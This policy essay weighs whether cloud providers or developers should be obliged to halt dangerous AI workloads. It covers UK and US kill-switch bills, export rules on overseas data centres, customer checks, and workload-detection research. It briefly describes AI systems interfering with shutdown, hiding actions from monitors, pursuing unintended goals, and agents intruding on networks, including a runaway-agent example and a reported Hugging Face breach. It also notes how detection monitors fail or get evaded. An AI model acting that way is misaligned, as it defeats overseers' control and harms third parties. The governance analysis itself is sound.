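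Supporters mainly cite the scale of the possible harm. Sobel told *The Telegraph*, in a comment that ControlAI reproduces, that AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the damage it did. Clement-Jones made a narrower case for his amendment, saying in remarks quoted by LBC that the government lacks a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. His argument assumes only that officials may someday have to stop a system quickly and will not want to spend the first hours looking for a legal basis, so it does not depend on any prediction about superintelligence.

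ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that a UK cloud provider welcomed efforts to protect national security but also wanted British firms to depend less on foreign technology. A British provider would gain customers if they did, but the point is still relevant because a minister can compel only companies within reach of British law.

Ministers did support some powers to give orders. In August, they proposed new powers over essential services that could include a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). Under these proposals, a minister could direct an electricity company, for example, to disable or stop using a supplier's product if it posed a risk to national security. Such an order would protect the company from the product, but it would not stop an attacker from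 running the same product elsewhere.

These vendor powers are drafted more carefully than the shutdown clauses. A direction must be necessary and proportionate, give reasons, and allow a reasonable period for compliance. The minister must first consult the recipient and the vendor where practicable. National security can override the duties to consult and give reasons. Neither shutdown clause expressly requires necessity or proportionality, although shutting down a whole data centre would usually do more damage than banning one supplier.

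In October the UK government moved towards regulating AI more directly. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported on 13 October that ministers planned to change legislation and incident response. An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to come.

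Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the bill as much broader. In her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and impose sanctions on those that did not comply. A developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

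The powers Smith describes would apply to the developer, mostly before anything had gone wrong. They could give officials some of the knowledge they would need before ordering a halt, but inspecting a company is different from ordering a data centre to shut down. As of 24 October, the bill was still before Parliament, and the new clause was due for debate on 26 October.

### The American bill and the model's operator

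The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives, defines its scope by AI model rather than by data center. It applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or similar interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

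Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme but could decline to adopt it. The scheme's options are slowing the model or limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

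The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

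That last category has no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it would include an office agent that deleted files nobody had asked it to delete. The British clauses, by contrast, require a compromise that could become catastrophic. Under the American bill, the main restraint on the Secretary is that any action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, tell users as far as it can how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then verify this through audits or inspections. Preserving the parameters would allow a mistaken shutdown to be reversed and give investigators something to examine.

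Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's qualifying revenue. SB 1047's fines for cloud providers would have been far smaller.

### Whether the bill reaches a cloud provider

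The bill does not mention cloud providers as a category, so whether it covers a provider depends on what that provider sells. Suppose a large cloud company offers another firm's model on its managed platform. It operates a system that incorporates the model, and it makes the model available through a hosted service, which is almost the wording of the bill's definition. If the company also meets the revenue threshold, it could well have to comply alongside the developer.

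The cloud company could make two arguments against this. The capability requirement concerns the covered technology "of such covered entity", and the company could claim that the model belongs to the developer. The ordinary meaning of "operates" weakens that claim, because the definition of a covered entity does not require a company to have built or to own the technology. The company could also dispute the revenue figure, because the bill does not settle whether gross revenue includes everything customers pay or only the platform's commission. If customers pay $600 million for the model and the platform keeps $100 million, the platform crosses the threshold only if the full $600 million counts.

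A provider that only rents out bare machines would probably fall outside the definition, because the customer installs and operates the model. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and might use the updates to include such providers. Unless that happened, renting out the machines would not by itself create a duty to halt anything.

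The security company's agent shows why this distinction matters. If the agent uses a leading model through a hosted service, its intrusions are a loss of control, and the Secretary could order the service's operator to suspend one account. If the security company has instead downloaded the same model and runs it on rented machines, the bill covers neither the security company, which earns far too little, nor the cloud provider, which is not operating the model. Nobody then has a duty to stop the agent, although the cloud provider could do so in minutes. The British clauses could apply to the rented machines, but only if the intrusions threatened a catastrophe.

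### What happened in June 2026

The closest thing to a real test of a duty to halt on a government order is the US suspension order to Anthropic. The June 2026 export-control directive concerned foreign nationals' access to the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone.

The order achieved its purpose. Anthropic complied, and no official had to persuade the company that its model was dangerous. But the directive restricted access by nationality, and Anthropic had no way to cut off users on that basis, so the halt also removed the models from American users, whom the directive did not cover.

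Better shutdown equipment alone would not have solved this. The Lieu bill would require an operator to be able to suspend a particular account, but an operator can't suspend foreign users' accounts unless it has checked which users are foreign, well before the order arrives. This may be harder when a cloud provider hosts the model, because the provider holds the customer accounts and the developer may not know who the users are. The provider may have a billing address, but a company in Texas can employ engineers of twenty nationalities. An order that depended on citizenship would require both firms to act, and it might be that neither knows the users' citizenship.

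The episode also shows the limits of a carefully drafted trigger. The US government based the directive on who was using the models, and issued it under export-control powers it already had. Officials did not have to show that a covered incident had occurred, as the Lieu bill would require, or that a British system had been compromised, as Sobel's clause would. Neither text would have authorised the suspension on the grounds the government used. A narrow AI shutdown law can restrict only the powers it creates, and a government with a broader law available may use that instead.

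In the debate that Westminster Brief transcribes, the British MP Onwurah cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 as an example of a foreign decision that could disrupt the British government's digital plans. British users had no vote on the American order and no representative who could question the official who gave it. Supporters value the accountability of a government order, but only citizens of the country giving it can hold the government to account, and the leading models serve users all over the world.

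### Speed, breadth and misuse

A provider with a rehearsed procedure might halt a workload within minutes of receiving a government order, but the official steps before the order take much longer. Under the American bill, a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, and the agency would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. Those steps can work for a dangerous model that people will go on using for months, but they are much too slow for an attack like the one by the security company's agent.

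The provider's contractual right to suspend a customer partly makes up for the delay before a government order. A provider that received a convincing complaint could stop the agent at once, and the government could issue an order if the provider refused or the customer moved to another provider. But this relies on the provider's goodwill during the hours when a halt would do the most good.

Appeals would also be slow. An American company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours might therefore wait a week for a first decision, which would come from the same official who gave the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

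The breadth of an order depends on the options the law provides. An official who can only shut down a whole data centre will either do too much or, more probably, hesitate. The American list of graduated measures is better, and a British version could borrow it, along with the necessity and proportionality test the government wrote for its own vendor directions.

Political misuse is harder to prevent by drafting. A government might use a shutdown power to punish a company that had criticised it, or threaten to use it in a negotiation. The American bill would make a pretext easy to find, because its category of unintended goals is vague and most widely used AI systems have probably done something their operators did not intend. The British trigger is harder to abuse, because a minister would have to point to an actual compromise and defend the decision in Parliament within days. However, Smith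 objects that the October clause introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for Parliament to examine them. The claim that governments are more accountable than companies is weaker when legislators have barely read the powers they are granting.

A government can also fail to give an order. It may depend on the company for its own services, want the investment that a large data centre brings, or not believe the warning. If the law required a halt only on a government order, a provider that knew a customer's agent was attacking hospitals could leave it running until an official ordered it to stop, without breaching its duty to halt.

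## The case for leaving the duty with developers and limiting providers to identity checks

Opponents of a halting duty think the law should focus on the companies that build AI models and the customers who use them. A developer would have to test its models, report serious incidents and pay for harm it should have prevented, and anyone who used a model to commit a crime would be held responsible for it. A cloud provider would have to check who its customers are and turn away anyone legally barred from renting its machines. It could still suspend a workload under its contracts, but it would have no duty to decide whether the workload was dangerous.

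### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The main argument for this division comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) explain that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will take any precaution that costs less than the damage it expects to avoid, and nobody pays for a more expensive, less effective one.

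Curl and Rozenshtein take no position on which AI laws to pass. They suggest that developers, and the businesses that build products on their models, may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as a model making up facts. When misuse is deliberate, the user who chose to do harm may be best placed to prevent it. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they think it may be right to make every company in the production chain liable for the whole loss.

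In the example of the security company's runaway agent, the company could have blocked the agent from every network address except those it was allowed to test, which might have taken an hour. The model's developer could have trained the model to look for evidence of permission before breaking into anything. The cloud provider would have had to investigate a customer whose normal business is breaking into systems, which would take more work and come later than the other two precautions.

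But the cheapest precaution sometimes fails, and a second one may be worth paying for. Suppose, with invented figures, that runaway agents at this company would cause £100,000 of damage a year. The address list costs £1,000 and prevents 90% of the damage, which leaves £10,000. If the provider spent £50,000 on constant monitoring, it would lose money even if it prevented all of the remaining damage. A £2,000 procedure for answering victims' complaints would be worthwhile if it prevented half of it, or £5,000. Once the agent is attacking people and nobody at the security company answers the phone, the provider may be the cheapest avoider left. The least-cost argument is therefore much weaker against a notice duty than against a monitoring duty, where it is a good one.

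Courts would also struggle to identify a single party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have made the model more cautious, the business offering it could have added a warning, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. People will disagree about which precaution would have cost the least and about who should have acted.

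### When the developer is the danger

A developer can be the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost and still fail to act, because it doesn't believe the warning, wants to finish before a competitor, or hasn't noticed the problem. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In such cases, a rule that leaves the duty with the developer relies on the company whose precautions have just failed.

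The penalties would have to be large enough to make developers careful in advance. Curl and Rozenshtein note that California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to report a safety incident or breaks its own safety framework. That maximum is 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. They mention compulsory insurance and an industry compensation fund, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents, as possible additions. Insurers could charge reckless developers more, and victims would be more likely to get paid, but neither measure would stop an attack that had already started.

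Supporters can reply that a regulator could order an established developer to stop without involving the cloud provider, as Lieu's bill would allow, and that a large American company has too much to lose to ignore the order. This is a good answer for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, provided somebody notices the danger in time, but it does not work for a thief running a stolen model or a developer hiding behind a shell company. Curl and Rozenshtein themselves observe that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within a court's reach. They think controls on computing power become more valuable when the wrongdoer is anonymous, foreign or an autonomous AI system.

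### Whether infrastructure should be neutral

Some opponents of a halting duty want cloud providers to act like telephone and electricity companies, which serve customers without listening to their calls or asking whether their factories make anything useful. Providers would rent machines to anyone who may lawfully rent them, and leave the police, the courts and regulators to deal with what customers do.

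Part of this argument concerns the power that a duty could give providers and officials. A few companies supply most of the market, so a customer that all of them refuse may be unable to operate. Some of these companies also develop AI models, and a duty to examine customers' training runs could mean examining a competitor's. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets such as training techniques. They also warn that officials with broad authority to cut off computing power might use it against companies the governing party dislikes, or as leverage for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

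However, cloud providers are not neutral now, because their contracts let them suspend customers on broad grounds. Without a legal duty, they would still decide whom to cut off, under rules they wrote themselves. Utilities are not completely neutral either, since an electricity company can disconnect a building with dangerous wiring. People don't generally take this as a judgment on the occupants.

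The comparison with wiring suggests that a provider should set neutrality aside when it can stop harm without forming an opinion about the customer's business, as when a rented machine is attacking a hospital. The case for neutrality is much stronger when the provider has to predict what a half-trained model might do next year, because it must then judge the whole project. Neutrality is also a poor defence against misuse by governments. Officials who want to punish a company could put it on a list of forbidden customers, and a provider that only checked identities would have to turn it away.

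### Blunter tools further up the chain

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages, from the makers of chips to the users of finished products, with cloud providers at the second. Companies nearer the beginning usually know less about what an AI system will be used for, so their interventions tend to be blunter. A model that can write an honest advertisement can also write a phishing email, and knowledge of virology can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. A business that runs an application can ban one use and allow the rest, but a cloud provider that turns off the machines behind the application stops every use.

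Cutting off a large AI developer to stop one harmful customer could also cut off hospitals and schools that use its models. This is a serious objection, but less so when the provider can identify the virtual machine behind an attack. Cloud measures also take effect faster than restrictions on chips. Curl and Rozenshtein think they are particularly useful when a fast response matters or when the government needs to know who is developing AI.

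Targeting misuse more precisely further down the chain also has a drawback, because somebody has to monitor individual uses. Curl and Rozenshtein say the businesses best placed to do this may lack the money or the incentive. An application company with two engineers might know exactly which customer is misusing its product, but only if one of them monitors how customers use it.

### Checks on who the customer is

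A provider can check a company's registration papers without reading its code, so people who oppose a duty to halt dangerous workloads can still accept a duty to check customers' identities. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for compulsory identity checks on the grounds that they would not show the government what customers do in private. The article, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes how Shenzhen University, which is linked to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. This became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

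The article compares the checks to those in banking, but banks must also report suspicious activity, so they have to examine what customers do with their accounts as well as who they are. A cloud scheme that copied banking in full would include some monitoring.

A post on the technology blog Interconnected, written shortly before President Biden's 2023 AI order, argues that who the customer is matters more than how much computing power it rents. American officials would presumably want to know about even a tiny workload if a terrorist group were running it. The post recommends constantly checking providers' customer lists against government blacklists and automatically reporting when an unknown customer suddenly starts using AI chips. It acknowledges that blacklisted organisations already hide behind subsidiaries and shell companies. It warns that the rules would favour the largest providers,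 which already have big compliance departments, and notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea.

The US Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The rule would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners. These companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have needed a procedure for refusing or closing an account when they could not establish who the customer was. The department could also have banned or restricted accounts held by particular foreign customers or by customers in particular countries.

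A separate part of the proposal would have required a provider to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The provider would not have had to stop the training.

Identity checks cost honest businesses money, and a determined criminal can get past them with a stolen identity. Curl and Rozenshtein add that developers may switch to less regulated providers abroad. A provider may also not know what a customer is training, which weakens the AI reports and is a reason to keep them separate from the identity checks.

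The two parts also had different origins. Curl and Rozenshtein trace the identity checks to a 2021 order from President Trump's first term, and the AI reports to Biden's revoked order. In March 2026 they called the status of customer checks "in flux". That spring, the Issues in Science and Technology article said cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers.

Congress has considered an even lighter measure. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department but would not require them to look for or report it, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

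### The Remote Access Security Act

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years they barely covered rentals. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, did not regard cloud services as exports. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on one in another country.

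The *Remote Access Security Act* would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to cover remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then require licences for remote access and penalise companies that provided such access without a licence. The US House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill's controls would depend on a finding that using an item remotely might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy. The government would make that finding, and the provider would only have to work out whether the resulting rule covered its customer.

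The Remote Access Security Act had not passed the Senate by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the Act is not passed before a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to start again.

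### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, before the Senate had acted. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented on it. It covers advanced AI chips that are subject to US export law and located in data centres outside the United States.

A company needs a licence to supply such chips if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

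To calculate a chip's processing performance, the bureau multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 15,832. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the score is the same. This avoids the ambiguity in SB 1047, whose threshold depended on which type of number one chose. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit of 12 million, which is 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B300 chips, 223 would be enough.

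A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of leading AI companies. At a third of its peak speed, it would take about two and a half years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that GPT-4 is thought to have needed. The rule therefore covers customers far below the scale at which SB 1047 would have required checks. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule can combine chips in several data centres if the sites share resources and work together, but it is unclear whether an operator must add up the chips that separate restricted customers use.

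#### How an export rule reaches a rented machine

The rule applies to chips that are already installed as well as to new shipments. If a data centre in Malaysia lawfully bought its chips to serve local banks and then rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved or changed owner. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in importing them.

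Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A chip supplier cannot protect itself by asking nothing, because it must ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

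The checks may also have to extend to the customer's own customers. A Singaporean company with no Chinese owners might use the rented chips to train a model for a Chinese firm. If the supplier or data centre knows this, and the computing power exceeds the threshold, the rule can apply. To find out who the model is for, the data centre may have to change its contract with the Singaporean company, which may have to question its own clients.

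Even this rule depends partly on what the workload is for, not only on identity and scale. It exempts computing power used only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. Anyone relying on the exemption has to know the workload's purpose, but nobody has to decide whether it is dangerous.

#### What happens without a licence

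Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The bureau decides applications case by case, so an operator could apply promptly and still have no answer in time.

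A customer whose data centre gets no licence will probably lose its machines, or enough of them to bring its use below the limit. The main restriction applies only above 12 million units, which suggests that a smaller service could continue. But the rule's transition provision does not define "significant", so a cautious operator might close the whole account rather than risk a penalty. A briefing for data-centre businesses on Mondaq (2026) puts the civil penalty for breaking US export controls at about $370,000 per violation, or twice the violation's value if that is higher, with up to 20 years in prison in serious criminal cases. An operator might also lose access to future chip shipments.

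The 90 days also give the customer time to finish a training run, or to copy its checkpoints and look for machines elsewhere. This makes the cut-off less disruptive than a sudden halt, but also less effective at stopping dangerous training, because someone training a harmful model could take the partly trained model with them.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It has now acted without one, and WilmerHale questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The firm also notes that the rule does not specify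 which prohibition the 90-day licences are meant to lift.

The bureau, however, says a 2023 rule already imposed part of this restriction by requiring a licence for chips when a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia had reportedly told customers that it would not sell to those who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, so providers also face pressure from their suppliers to turn customers away.

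#### Identity without observed danger

The November rule weakens the claim that the law could not require a company to stop serving a customer whose workload it does not understand. In February, an overseas data centre may have to do this because of who owns the customer and how many chips it uses, even if the operator has not found that the customer attacked anyone or that its model is unsafe. The government has judged that such customers in general should not have this much computing power, and it can grant a licence when it thinks that judgment is wrong in a particular case.

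That makes the duty fairly easy to apply, but it covers only danger that comes with the customer's nationality or ownership. A provider would need a licence to let a Chinese company train a cancer-detection model on 800 H100s in Malaysia. If the British security company let its agent attack hospitals from the same building, the rule would not require anyone to stop the attack. As the National Law Review article points out, the rule also does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the United States, even if the customer is a Chinese company, because chips installed there have not been exported.

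## What a provider can learn about a customer's workload

The November export rule requires the operator of an overseas data centre to know who owns its customers and how many chips they use. Cloud providers can usually get this information from contracts and bills. A duty to halt dangerous workloads would also require them to determine whether a customer is training a model or running one, and whether the job is dangerous, which are both harder. Researchers are getting better at telling training from inference, but whether a job is dangerous depends on what the model can do and what the customer intends, which billing records don't show.

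### The records that providers already keep

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small providers. They found that providers already collect most of the information they would need to identify a customer and measure its computing use.

| Information | Examples | What it helps to establish | Do providers collect it? |
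|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Names, billing addresses, payment cards, internet addresses, times of access | Who the customer is | Yes |
| Billing records | Type and number of machines, hours of use | Amount of computing, and roughly what type of job | Yes, to charge for the service |
| Cluster readings | Power consumption, network traffic between machines | Amount of computing and type of job | Yes, for maintenance |
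| Readings from each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Amount of computing and type of job | Some providers do |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | What the customer is actually doing | No, by design |

Customers supply much of the information a provider has about them, and they can lie. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers look more closely at the few customers able to train a leading model, as banks do with high-risk clients, for example by commissioning intelligence reports on their owners. No provider would do that for a company renting eight chips for a weekend. Billing records are much harder for a customer to falsify, because the provider creates them.

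The contents of a job would reveal the most, but providers have promised not to look at them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares the promises of the three largest providers. Amazon promises not to access customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit, since they let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

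### Counting operations

A provider applying Egan and Heim's cut-off would work out a customer's total from four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend some of their time waiting for data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the provider assumes 40% utilisation:

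10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about one and a half times the common estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and a little under a third of SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The bill gives the exact number of chips and hours, but the provider has to guess the utilisation unless it takes measurements. At 20% utilisation the total falls to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, and at 60% it rises to about 4.6 × 10²⁵. If a law set its threshold at 2 × 10²⁵, whether this customer counted as over it would depend on the provider's guess. The provider can estimate utilisation more accurately by reading the counters on each chip that record how many instructions it has carried out, or by measuring how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory. It can also use the power each machine draws, although power does not rise in exact proportion to the work done.

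Even a perfect count of computing use gives only the customer's total, which is the most that any one job could have used. The bill would look the same whether the customer trained one large model, trained thirty small ones or answered millions of chatbot questions.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference put different demands on hardware. In inference, a model processes text in a forward pass through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, and an update that makes the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much as the forward pass alone. A large training run also exchanges a lot of data between its own machines and very little with the internet, while a chatbot constantly receives questions and sends answers over the internet.

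In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. They warned that researchers in this field had mostly studied jobs they ran themselves, on only a few kinds of machine. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, because a provider could report an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports better results from readings that Nvidia chips already supply. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. The runs included AI training and inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and misclassified 3.06% of the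 other work as training.

A provider can take these readings easily when it controls the software underneath a customer's virtual machine. If it rents out whole computers, it may need a separate instrument. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. They designed the method for inspectors who do not trust the operator and would need physical access to its machines, which a cloud provider that owns the machines already has.

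In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. The monitoring model learned from recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm when the current looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small AI model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

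At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a provider with 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 an hour. The provider could ignore alarms unless many connected chips raised them together, but a test on one chip can't show how well that would work. The monitor also depended on complete recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out idle periods, the monitor treated almost all idle time as suspicious. A different gap in the recordings made it raise no alarms at all, even during forbidden training, so an inspector would have had no sign that it was broken. Kimpson suggests testing the monitor with known training to expose such failures.

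Even a data centre's landlord, who may see only the power entering the building, might be able to spot a large training run. The chips in such a run compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. But the method was tested on simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger it.

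None of these four experiments used a real cluster of thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and each current probe measured only one. Customers can also disguise their jobs, and Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest unfamiliar cases.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also come to look more alike as models do more computing while they answer questions and as developers keep adapting finished models. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, already mixes the two, because the model spends much of the run producing answers for software to score.

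If a provider had another reason to act, knowing the type of job would still help, because mistakenly halting a training run usually does less harm than halting a service people are using.

### Why size says little about danger

Two training runs of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations can produce very different models, such as one that translates legal documents and one that can plan a cyberattack. The size of a run doesn't predict what a test of the finished model will find, but it is a reason to test, because unexpected abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models.

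Size is an even weaker sign for inference. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the security company's runaway agent uses a model with 100 billion parameters and processes 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred long novels. That takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single server with eight H100s could perform in about seven hours at 10% utilisation. The 90-day training run used more than a million times as much. A provider that looked only for large workloads would therefore miss the agent and flag popular chatbots instead.

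*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether providers could instead look for unusual patterns of inference. This might work for tasks that can be misused and benefit from a lot of computing, such as searching software for security flaws. But such misuse might not need enough computing to stand out from other customers' workloads, or might stop standing out as heavy use became normal.

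An engineer can't tell what a model can do by reading the customer's code or looking through the model's billions of parameters. Someone has to run the model and test it, which a cloud provider normally cannot do.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even if somebody invented a good test for danger, most of the workloads it flagged could be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5 of a provider's 10,000 large workloads are dangerous, and that the test detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 dangerous workloads and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

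Because dangerous workloads are so rare, even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the provider halted every flagged workload, it would halt about 22 harmless workloads for each dangerous one. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help a great deal, but about two-thirds of the flags would still be wrong.

How often a classifier's labels are right depends heavily on the mix of jobs. When Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97.4% of the time, but more than 60% of their runs were training. If only 1% of a provider's jobs were training, only about a quarter of those labels would be right at the same error rates. Identifying training is also much easier than determining whether a job is dangerous.

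The same technology could be quite useful for checking a victim's complaint even if it is nearly useless for scanning all customers. Suppose the provider applies the imaginary danger test only to 100 workloads that somebody has complained about, and that 20 of these are dangerous. The test would flag 18 dangerous workloads and, on average, fewer than one harmless one, so about 96% of the flags would be right. The figure of 20 is also invented, and many malicious complaints would lower it.

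A provider could also respond to a flag by asking the customer questions instead of halting the workload. A small team could investigate 104 customers, and many would have a simple explanation. Whether the provider could wait for their answers depends partly on who would have to pay for a mistake.

### What confidential computing hides

A customer can prevent an investigator from looking inside a flagged workload by using confidential computing. Cloud providers already encrypt stored data and data travelling across their networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine could read it at that point. Confidential computing processes the data in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read.

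Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer it, according to Lu, and customers can also keep their own encryption keys. On Amazon's system, staff doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. A customer can therefore hide its model, its training data, and the questions and answers that pass through the model.

The provider still knows whose account it is, how many machines the customer has rented and for how long, and it can still turn those machines off. It can measure how much power the chips draw. Data leaving the machines crosses its network, so it can see roughly how much goes to which address, even if it can't read any of it.

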